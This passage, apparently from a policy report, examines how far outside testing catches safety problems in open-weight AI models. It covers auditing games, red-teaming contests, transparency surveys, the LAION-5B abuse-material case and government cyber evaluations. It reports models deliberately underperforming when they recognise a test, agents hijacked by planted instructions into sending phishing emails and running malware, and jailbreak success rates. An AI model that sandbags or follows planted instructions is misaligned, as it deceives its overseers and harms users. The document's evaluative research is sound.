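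The auditors also had a strong hint. In its simplest test, for example, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) told the AI auditor that the model had learned to hide a secret word. The AuditBench agent knew that its target had a planted behaviour. All 56 models had one, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would flag a harmless model. Someone examining a real release doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide when to stop looking.

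Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow retraining can leave clear traces inside a model, while a problem that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. But most developers don't train their models to mislead auditors. The sandbagging game more closely resembles the case of a dishonest developer, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it may have produced models that are harder to detect than those that sandbag by accident. Both studies also relied mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, so their numbers may not apply to other models.

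Publishing training data wouldn't be enough to show that a model is safe either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

### DEF CON 2023

Public red-teaming events are less controlled but involve far more people. The best documented took place in 2023 and 2024 at DEF CON, an annual hacking convention in Las Vegas. OpenAI ran a larger contest on one of its own open-weight models in 2025.

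| | DEF CON 2023 | DEF CON 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight closed models | OLMo, fully open | gpt-oss-20b, open-weight |
| People who took part or joined | 2,244 | 495 | More than 5,900 |
| Reports or entries | 6,384 | 200 | More than 600 |
| Accepted or winning | 2,702 accepted | No total published | 10 winners |
| Prizes | Three graphics cards worth $4,500 each | $7,400 paid out of $10,000 | $500,000 |

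The White House supported the 2023 event. Participants could use the models only by chatting with them. They chose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to invent a law. The organisers' figures in *Generative Red Team Challenge* show that judges accepted about 42% of participants' reports.

Participants found it easy to make the models state falsehoods. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* gives success rates of 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. Getting a model to break its own rules was harder. Most of these reports therefore measured how easily ordinary people could trigger a weakness that every developer already knew about. That is useful, but it is different from finding an unknown danger.

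Participants also divided their attention unevenly, holding 2,350 conversations about the credit card and only 191 about whether a model treats minority and majority groups inconsistently because its developer overcorrected for bias. The credit card task is a fun puzzle, while showing inconsistent treatment takes patient comparison. Anderson saw a similar problem in software, where volunteers work on what interests them. An organiser can at least see the gap and offer more money for the neglected task.

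The event mainly produced data. The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) said the results would help researchers learn how well the companies' safeguards worked. The organisers' figures show the number of accepted reports but not whether any company changed its model in response.

### DEF CON 2024 and the OLMo model

The 2024 event, described in *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), is a better test of openness. Participants attacked OLMo, one of the most open language models, together with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and answers. Staff from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo, helped judge the reports.

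The organisers wanted evidence of systematic flaws, so participants had to show that the system behaved differently from the description in its model card. For example, if the card listed a refusal rate of at least 95% for a certain kind of toxic question, one bad answer from OLMo would not contradict it. Most reports failed at the first stage of review, usually because they contained only one example of a known type of failure.

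This was hard for people used to ordinary hacking. The organisers soon added a $50 bounty for an interesting single failure and kept the $500 bounty for evidence of a wider one. Participants then produced so many jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that the organisers stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. The rules at first frustrated one security engineer, who eventually earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small early payments.

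Colin Shea-Blymyer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, won the prize for best single report. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how he asked OLMo for help with laws that don't exist. It readily summarised an invented Nevada bill. His first version had eight such prompts, and the judges asked for 20.

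The institute responded by adding to the model card that OLMo isn't suitable for legal advice. Its other documentation already said so, but participants hadn't seen it. The change helps a careful company choosing a model, though OLMo itself would still answer the same questions. McGregor and colleagues expected the reports to improve later versions of OLMo and WildGuard, including their resistance to jailbreaks the institute hadn't known about.

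OLMo's weights were public, but most of the accepted reports came from people using a chat interface. The organisers had intended the interface as a warm-up before participants moved on to more powerful tools, but few did. Participants had two days and faced slow responses and unfamiliar rules, so they had little chance to use the weights. Judges helped them by explaining why a report had failed and letting them try again.

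Testers with access only to the weights would also have missed one of the problems. While reviewing reports, the judges noticed that the event's version of WildGuard was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, and OLMo didn't always refuse. The fault lay in how the organisers had connected the two models, and companies that build products on open models can easily introduce similar faults.

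Judging took a lot of work because each of the 200 reports needed something like a small peer review, and some needed legal or chemical knowledge. From the second day, the organisers accepted only reports in English because the judges had difficulty with languages such as Japanese and Korean. This meant the event could no longer find flaws that appear only in other languages. Singapore's government tried to fill part of that gap later in 2024. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages.

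### The gpt-oss contest

OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming* reported that the company announced a red-teaming contest the same day for the smaller model, which can run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* reported that teams of up to five had 21 days to enter and that ten winners would receive $50,000 each.

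MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) notes that more than 5,900 people joined the challenge and judges ranked over 600 entries. Split equally, the prize money would have been about $800 per entry, but almost all the teams got nothing. A professional team that needs to cover its costs probably won't accept those odds, though people with a good idea and some free time may.

Participants reported several kinds of flaw. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, the contestant ndurner describes presenting ways round the safeguards, leaks of user-supplied documents, and deliberate underperformance when the model recognised a test. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and was one of the ten winners, focused on failures in software agents built with the model.

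After finding a way past the safeguards, one team used the open weights to examine the model's internal activity and learn why the method worked. The weakness also affected o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Research on an open model can therefore help protect closed ones, if the developer hears about it first. Attackers can also use an open model to prepare attacks on a closed one.

OpenAI's red-teaming contest for gpt-oss accepted only novel flaws, according to *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025). This rule encourages original research and saves judges from reading hundreds of similar jailbreaks. But the contest did not pay testers to report how often common attacks succeed or which dangers they looked for but did not find, and a company deciding whether to use gpt-oss would also want that information.

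ndurner writes that fifteen teams presented their work at the closing symposium, but doesn't mention any change to gpt-oss. OpenAI could use the findings in later models, but the contest began on the day gpt-oss was released, so every flaw it uncovered was already in the released model.

### Testing closed models in the same way

Organised testing works on closed models too. The 2023 DEF CON event, where nobody could inspect the models, had more than four times as many participants as the OLMo event a year later. The company Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute that included closed models and offered $171,800 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for it. Testers broke every model, and government staff reviewed disputed results.

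Some closed developers also run standing bug bounty programmes. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, cites Anthropic's August 2024 announcement that it was expanding a bounty for flaws in its models' safety. Such a programme offers payment and a place to send reports without publishing anything.

Participation also falls after sign-up in both open and closed contests. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency competition to find triggers hidden in forecasting models, in which only 230 of 1,396 entrants submitted a solution. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports 504 registrations and 217 active participants in a 2025 contest on breaking AI safeguards. About 98% of the active participants solved the introductory challenge, and about 34% solved the last one. The number of people who sign up is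 therefore a poor guide to how many can find a difficult flaw, even when organisers have set the task and provided the tools.

None of these events isolates the effect of openness. To isolate it, an organiser would have to offer two similar groups the same model, prizes and deadline, and give the weights to only one group. The 2023 and 2024 DEF CON events differed in nearly every respect, including what counted as a successful report. Still, given the numbers, it is hard to credit openness with attracting testers. Publicity, prizes and an easy interface seem to have attracted them in both years.

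The weights mattered more for what they allowed a few testers to do. The gpt-oss team used them to explain the weakness it had found, and auditors in the sandbagging game used them to retrain the models. The weights also protect uninvited testers, because a closed developer can suspend a tester's account, but stopping someone who has a copy of the model is much harder. McGregor and colleagues say that weak legal protection and a lack of reporting channels have discouraged independent testing. Even testers who have the weights may struggle to find anyone at the company to read their reports.

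Organisers also influence what testers find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) and found large differences in their instructions. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions for different harms and levels of detail, and had an AI attacker follow each of the 45 rewritten sets against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in total.

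Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the harm either very broadly or very precisely than when they were in between. Including examples was associated with more successes, and defining the harm with fewer. Human testers may react differently, but the results of a red-teaming event clearly depend on who wrote the instructions. Feffer and colleagues therefore want organisers to publish them. Otherwise, a developer could choose instructions that make its model look safe, whether or not the weights are open.

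## Surveys of released models: what is disclosed and who examines it

Contests and auditing games cover few models, while Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, hosted more than three million by September 2026. The EU exemption also covers obscure models, so the many-eyes argument has to hold for ordinary releases as well as for the few that attract prize money. Several surveys help test the first two conditions, that developers disclose enough and that someone competent examines what they disclose.

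### Openness in 14 parts

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University, object to sorting models into open and closed. In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), they rated more than 45 text and image generators as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 dimensions. Some dimensions cover what the developer releases, such as the training data, code, weights and licence. Others cover documentation, including scientific papers and model cards, and a few cover how people can access the model.

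Many systems that developers called open source were open-weight at best, and developers often withheld information about training and fine-tuning data. People could download the weights of both BloomZ, from an international research collaboration, and Meta's Llama 2, but BloomZ scored near the top and Llama 2 near the bottom. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that no single feature, such as the licence, should decide whether a model counts as open.

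The AI Act's list covers weights, architecture, information on use and a suitable licence, but leaves out most of the 14 dimensions. None of the 14 is devoted to safety testing, so even a high score wouldn't show that a developer had published its safety test results.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. None of the 16 releases provided that detail. Fully open models exist, including one from a Swiss public consortium that Mozilla describes, but people increasingly choose models that are less open. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 2025 was the first year in which open-weight models without disclosed training data had more downloads than models that meet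 the definition.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, covers safety tests. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), awards a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about its most important model. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks; and 36 concern what happens after release.

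Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The 13 companies could then correct the scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how willing it is to work with the researchers. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the five open developers, did not submit reports, so the researchers searched for the information themselves.

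The five companies with open-weight models averaged about 50 points, and the eight with closed models about 35. Most of that gap comes from IBM, whose score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. Without IBM, the open developers averaged about 39. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues count among the most influential open developers, averaged 30.

The totals also hide large differences between topics. The table shows the share of the available points that each open developer received.

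| Topic | IBM | AI21 Labs | Meta | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Average of eight closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 13% |
| How the developer obtained its data | 100% | 92% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| What the data contain | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 28% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
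| Monitoring after release | 100% | 71% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 45% |

All five open developers scored well on basic facts such as size and architecture, which are close to what the EU exemption requires. Three of them disclosed little about data and even less about safety. Alibaba received no points for risks or safeguards with Qwen 3, whose weights anyone can download.

Only four of the 13 companies met the index's standard for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results with the model. They were the open developers IBM and AI21 Labs and the closed developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Only IBM published the code and prompts others would need to repeat its risk tests.

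The monitoring row matters for the fourth condition, reporting, because it covers whether a company offers bounties, explains how outsiders can report a flaw, and states its policy on legal action against researchers who test in good faith. DeepSeek and Alibaba received none of the seven points.

Earlier editions found a similar split. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), open developers disclosed 53% of the items about resources, compared with 9% for closed developers, but closed developers scored higher on risks and safeguards. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the median open developer scored 5.5 points higher than the median closed developer, largely because open developers disclosed more about resources. Changes over time are harder to interpret. The average score fell from 58 to 41 between 2024 and 2025, but the researchers had replaced or revised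 91 of the 100 items and made several stricter.

A point in the index shows that a company published something, not that its model is safe. The index also leaves out nonprofits such as the Allen Institute for AI, whose OLMo models would probably have raised the average for open developers. The scores describe the companies' leading models as of May 2025, most of which have since been replaced.

### What model cards contain

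Most developers on Hugging Face are too small for any index to cover, and a model card is often the only documentation they provide. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards. They found that fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, and that developers rarely filled in the section on limitations. In a later study, Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 cards against the AI Act's documentation list for high-risk systems. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information about safety.

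Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for signs that developers were responding to the Act itself. They collected the cards, discussions and change records of every public repository created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Two people classified the search results by hand. They discarded many false matches, partly because the search term "aia" is also the language code for Arosi.

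About two million models had a card, and 1,012 of those cards, or roughly one in 2,000, mentioned the Act. In 94% of these, the mention was a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or short paragraph. Some developers said their model complied, while others said compliance was the user's responsibility. The statements mostly concerned who was responsible and gave little information about how anyone had complied.

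A few developers argued that the Act did not cover them. One treated 10^23 operations as the minimum for a general-purpose model under the Act. That figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and a model below it can still be part of a system that is subject to separate duties.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers say nothing because they assume the open-source exemption applies to them, though nobody asked these developers what they believed. The researchers warn that uploading a model to Hugging Face isn't enough to qualify, since the developer also needs a suitable licence and must publish information about the model. Many models probably don't qualify, since an earlier study by Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form.

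A missing reference to the Act is also weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because most of these models are probably too small for the duties on general-purpose models to apply. According to Hugging Face (2026), the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. A model of that size would have to process about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 operations, far more than developers normally use at that size. A developer can also publish a copyright policy or a training summary without naming the Act.

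### Less documentation than a closed model

Open Future, a European think tank that supports open source, criticised the EU AI Act's open-source exemption soon after negotiators agreed on it. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) argued that the Act already had a sensible structure, with basic documentation for all general-purpose models and stricter duties for the most advanced. The basic duties would add little work for well-run open-source projects, it argued, because they document their work anyway. Exempting open models would let them "get away with being less transparent and less well-documented" than closed ones, and would attract developers who wanted to avoid the duties. Open Future proposed keeping the exemption for AI systems and dropping it for models.

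A second article, Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024), added that lawmakers seemed to rely on a custom among open-source developers of disclosing information about their training data. The developers of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral had disclosed almost nothing about theirs, which showed that no such custom existed.

Both articles discuss drafts, but the final Act kept the feature they criticise. Open Future is right about regulators, who may find that an exempt developer has no record of its tests. The argument is weaker for the public, because outsiders often know more about an open model than about a closed one, whose developer gives its technical file to the authorities on request but doesn't have to publish it. In the transparency index, Alibaba received 75% of the points for basic facts about its model, while Google and OpenAI received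 none.

Developers may also call a restricted release "open" to gain regulatory relief or a better reputation, which critics call open-washing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) treats it as one of several ways companies could technically comply with the AI Act while defeating its purpose. A company might withhold documentation, use a restrictive licence, release a model that is too expensive for most people to run, or leave out the safety filters that normally accompany the model.

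These are predictions that draw on examples from other fields. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the Act was so new that there was little documentation of companies avoiding it in practice. The Commission's later guidelines blocked one of the tactics by disqualifying the most restrictive licences. A company may still qualify for the exemption while using the others, and a model that few people can afford to run will get little outside testing.

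The financial incentive for open-washing is probably modest. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, but the exemption for general-purpose models lifts only some of the Act's lighter duties. Few companies would give away a valuable model to save that amount. More likely, companies that planned to publish the weights anyway, perhaps to win customers from a rival, will skip the documentation because the law allows it.

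### Testing the weights instead of reading the file

A defender of the exemption can reply that published weights are better evidence than any document. A technical file describes the tests the developer chose to run, and the authorities have to trust the description. Anyone with the weights can run a different test or retrain the model, as the auditors did in the sandbagging game. The downloaded copy never changes, so someone else can check the result years later, whereas a company can alter a closed model between tests.

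This reply works well for questions that a test can settle, such as whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, but less well for questions about how the developer made the model. If the training data included the questions from a safety test, for example, a good score on that test means little. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, and outsiders can't easily work this out from the weights.

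In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative argues that when a developer shares neither data nor code, its early decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. Later developers can retrain the model to change its behaviour, but they may not know what to correct.

Weights and documents therefore have different uses, and an exemption that accepts one in place of the other loses something even if people examine the weights thoroughly. The reply also assumes that somebody runs the tests. A regulator can use the documentation for an obscure model as soon as they open it, but they can learn nothing from its weights until someone with the right skills spends time on them.

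### Where the downloads go

Download figures give a first idea of which models people notice. In March 2026, Hugging Face reported that the 200 most popular models on its platform, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. About half of all models on the platform had fewer than 200 downloads each.

Its summer report gave more extreme figures. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, leaving less than 1% for the other 2.9 million or so. Growth alone can't explain how much the two reports differ on the number of rarely downloaded models, so Hugging Face may have changed how it counts. In both reports, a very large share of released models have almost no users who could come across a flaw.

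This concentration is partly reassuring about harm to a model's own users. Flaws in models that nobody runs don't harm users, and testing the 200 most downloaded models would cover about half of all downloads. Those tests could also help people who use adapted versions, since a weakness in the original may well carry over. More than 113,000 models on Hugging Face derive from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

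Retraining a model can weaken safeguards that worked in the original. Models from independent developers, who often compress or retrain other people's models, accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many people therefore run a version that the original developer never tested.

Popularity is a worse guide to the danger of deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one capable model and doesn't care how many others use it. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), cites Hugging Face's summer report that, among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. If testers choose models by downloads, they will spend most of their time on models too weak to help with a serious attack.

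Downloads are also a poor count of people, because automated systems inflate the totals by repeatedly fetching the same small models. Hugging Face reports that activity around an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

That short period matters if reviewers lose interest as quickly as everyone else. In the discovery model used earlier, if 1,000 reviewers each find a particular flaw at a rate of 0.001 a year, there is an 86.5% chance that at least one of them finds it within two years. If they all stop after six weeks, the chance is about 11%. Safety researchers may well keep working on a model longer than ordinary users do, particularly if it becomes a standard test subject, but nobody seems to have measured this.

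Hugging Face also has a discussion page for each model, where outsiders can report problems or propose changes. Only 7.9% of the models in Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' data had even one discussion, on any subject. Most of the models therefore received no feedback through the most obvious channel, though outsiders may have examined some of them and published their findings elsewhere.

The few discussions about the AI Act are not encouraging either. Across models, datasets and applications, 15 threads alleged violations of the Act. One user started ten of them, and in three cases other people reported that user for spam.

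### Research with a model and research on it

Scientists use open weights a great deal. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 250 papers that used open language models in ways that required access to the weights. It identified seven kinds of use, including retraining a model for a new task and examining its internal workings. Many of these studies would have been difficult or impossible with a closed model, which is a strong argument for open release.

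The argument that outsiders are checking released models for safety is much weaker. A hospital researcher who retrains a model to sort medical notes will learn how well it sorts them, and someone who compresses a model to run on a phone will measure its speed and accuracy. Either might notice a safety problem by accident, but an audit involves deciding which dangers to look for, testing for them, and reporting the results, including which dangers the tests did not find.

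Even safety research often doesn't audit the model it uses. In the AuditBench and sandbagging studies, experts spent a lot of time examining versions of Meta's Llama, but only to look for planted behaviours. The results provide a good deal of evidence about auditing tools but very little about whether Meta's original model was safe to release.

The Georgetown researchers selected papers whose research required model weights, so their study can't show what share of research consists of audits. A count of papers also wouldn't show how many models have been examined, since a hundred papers on attacks against the same Llama model would add to what people know about Llama without covering a second model.

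Nobody appears to have measured how many released models receive an independent safety evaluation. The closest figure in the transparency index is that five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. IBM and AI21 Labs were the only open developers among the five. The developers commissioned those evaluations, so the figure doesn't show what the public does with the weights. AI models have no equivalent of the vulnerability databases behind the studies of Linux and Firefox, and even those databases don't record careful tests that found nothing.

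Auditors in the sandbagging game spent an average of 48 person-hours on each model. At that rate, five or six full-time volunteers could examine the 200 most downloaded models in about a year. Examining the 1.5% of repositories (roughly 44,000) that account for nearly all downloads would take about 1,200 volunteers the same time. AI auditors could considerably reduce the number of people needed, and many of the small models need little or no testing for dangerous capabilities. But the auditors in the game did poorly, so 48 hours may be too few for a model with hidden capabilities.

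## Safety problems found in open datasets and models after release

Nobody keeps a register of independent safety evaluations, so the main record of outside scrutiny is the cases that investigators have published. The same questions apply to each case: what was public, who investigated and who paid them, how long it took to find the problem, and what could still be fixed once it was found.

### LAION-5B

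LAION, a German nonprofit run largely by volunteers, released the dataset LAION-5B in March 2022 for training image generators and similar models. It consisted of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each paired with a caption. LAION didn't store the images, so anyone training a model had to download them from the original sites. Stability AI and Hugging Face helped pay for the work.

By then, researchers had already found serious problems in a smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, released in August 2021. Within two months, Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe had typed ordinary words into a public search page for the dataset and reported that it contained pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs. Google's researchers acknowledged the same kinds of content in May 2022, when they explained why they would not release Imagen, an image generator trained partly on LAION-400M.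 In 2023, Birhane and other colleagues compared the old dataset with a large part of the new one and found that the rate of hateful captions had risen by nearly 12%.

These early warnings were public and correct, but LAION still released the larger dataset. The warnings also gave no measurements of child sexual abuse material, which most researchers can't look for because viewing or storing it is a crime in most countries.

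David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the dataset without looking at the images. Starting in September 2023, he took links that LAION's classifier had rated as probably unsafe and used Microsoft's PhotoDNA service to compare the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. He then searched for other entries that resembled the matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity with the legal authority to handle such images, helped confirm the results.

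Thiel published his findings in December 2023, almost 21 months after the release of LAION-5B. He reported 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. He thought the true number was significantly higher, because many links no longer worked and the fingerprint lists were incomplete.

The suspected items made up about one in 1.8 million entries in LAION-5B. Someone who looked at 10,000 random images would have had a 99.4% chance of seeing none of them. That helps explain why so many people used the dataset without reporting the problem, and why a leading machine learning conference gave the paper describing the dataset an award in 2022. Finding the images took a specialist with access to fingerprint lists that few organisations hold.

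LAION took its datasets offline as the Stanford report came out. It then worked with Stanford, the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation to remove 2,236 suspect links, and released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Anyone with an old copy could compare the two versions and delete the same entries, but LAION could not make them do so.

Deleting links from the dataset did not change models that developers had already trained on the images. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B, had been available since August 2022. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless their developers had added safeguards. Runway, the company that had published version 1.5, withdrew it from Hugging Face in August 2024 and described the move as the planned retirement of an unmaintained model. Other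 people put their copies back online. Stability AI had filtered explicit images more strictly for version 2.0 in November 2022, but many users preferred the older version.

Openness made this discovery possible. OpenAI has never published the images it used to train its DALL-E generators, so nobody outside the company could run the same check on them, and the lack of a similar report is little evidence of what they contain. But the EU's open-release exemption would not have guaranteed the discovery, because it doesn't require developers to publish their training data. The AI Act does require a training summary, but that would not have helped Thiel much, since he needed the individual links.

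### Government tests of Chinese models

Outsiders now examine the most prominent open-weight models much faster, and governments do much of this work. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The most secure of them, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Software agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, these agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

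A company choosing a model for its agents would want to know this, but the evaluation also had a political purpose. The president's AI Action Plan had called for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The study doesn't cleanly compare open models with closed ones, because the US group included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, the company or anyone else can run a similar test on the same model, which limits how far politics can distort such results.

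Independent tests can also correct a developer's own account. According to DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI reported on 1 May 2026 that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained the model on their answers. V4 Pro scored 90% to OpenAI's GPT-5.5's 96% on a public set of difficult science questions, but 44% to 78% on a private programming test.

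CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing. It treats the AI models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and assumes that model i solves task j with probability

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, which makes the odds about 14 times higher for GPT-5.5. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

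CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that outsiders can use published weights to test a model's safety when its developer says little about it. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without any results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and measured all three within about three weeks.

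None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused to develop working attacks on known software flaws when testers stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than US models did.

A month later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In the first, a model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Chrome and tries to build attacks that exploit them. In the second, it attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's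 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average US score on the first test.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score for building attacks | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best |

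Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the one complete attack suggests a danger to small, poorly protected companies more than to well-defended ones.

The institutes published these results on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by the 27th. Four days is enough to warn defenders, but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again. Testing before release also limited the institutes to a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, whereas CAISI could run any test it chose on GLM-5.2.

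### A lag of four to seven months

If open models reliably trail closed ones, people get some warning of what the next open release will be able to do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates this warning time for hacking. For each open model, the institute looked for the leading closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between their releases.

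On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one five months older. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The range makes V4 Pro look better than it is. On the network attack, it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

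The estimate also predates GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts that model six to seven months behind on cyber. The lag therefore seems to have lasted through another generation, but it may change. AISI warned that its figures couldn't show how soon open models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

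AISI describes the lag as a short window in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar. The window is very short compared with the repair backlog. At the rate maintainers have been patching the flaws Anthropic reported to them, they would fix roughly 400 to 700 in four to seven months, but almost 4,500 were waiting in November.

Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Low prices help attackers as much as they help volunteers who want to audit code. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

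### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and gave the first warning about it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai gave trusted partners access in the meantime and launched a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws.

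*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons. It also lists the protections that Z.ai said it had added: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai can screen and monitor people who use its own service, but when someone runs a downloaded copy, only the training still applies.

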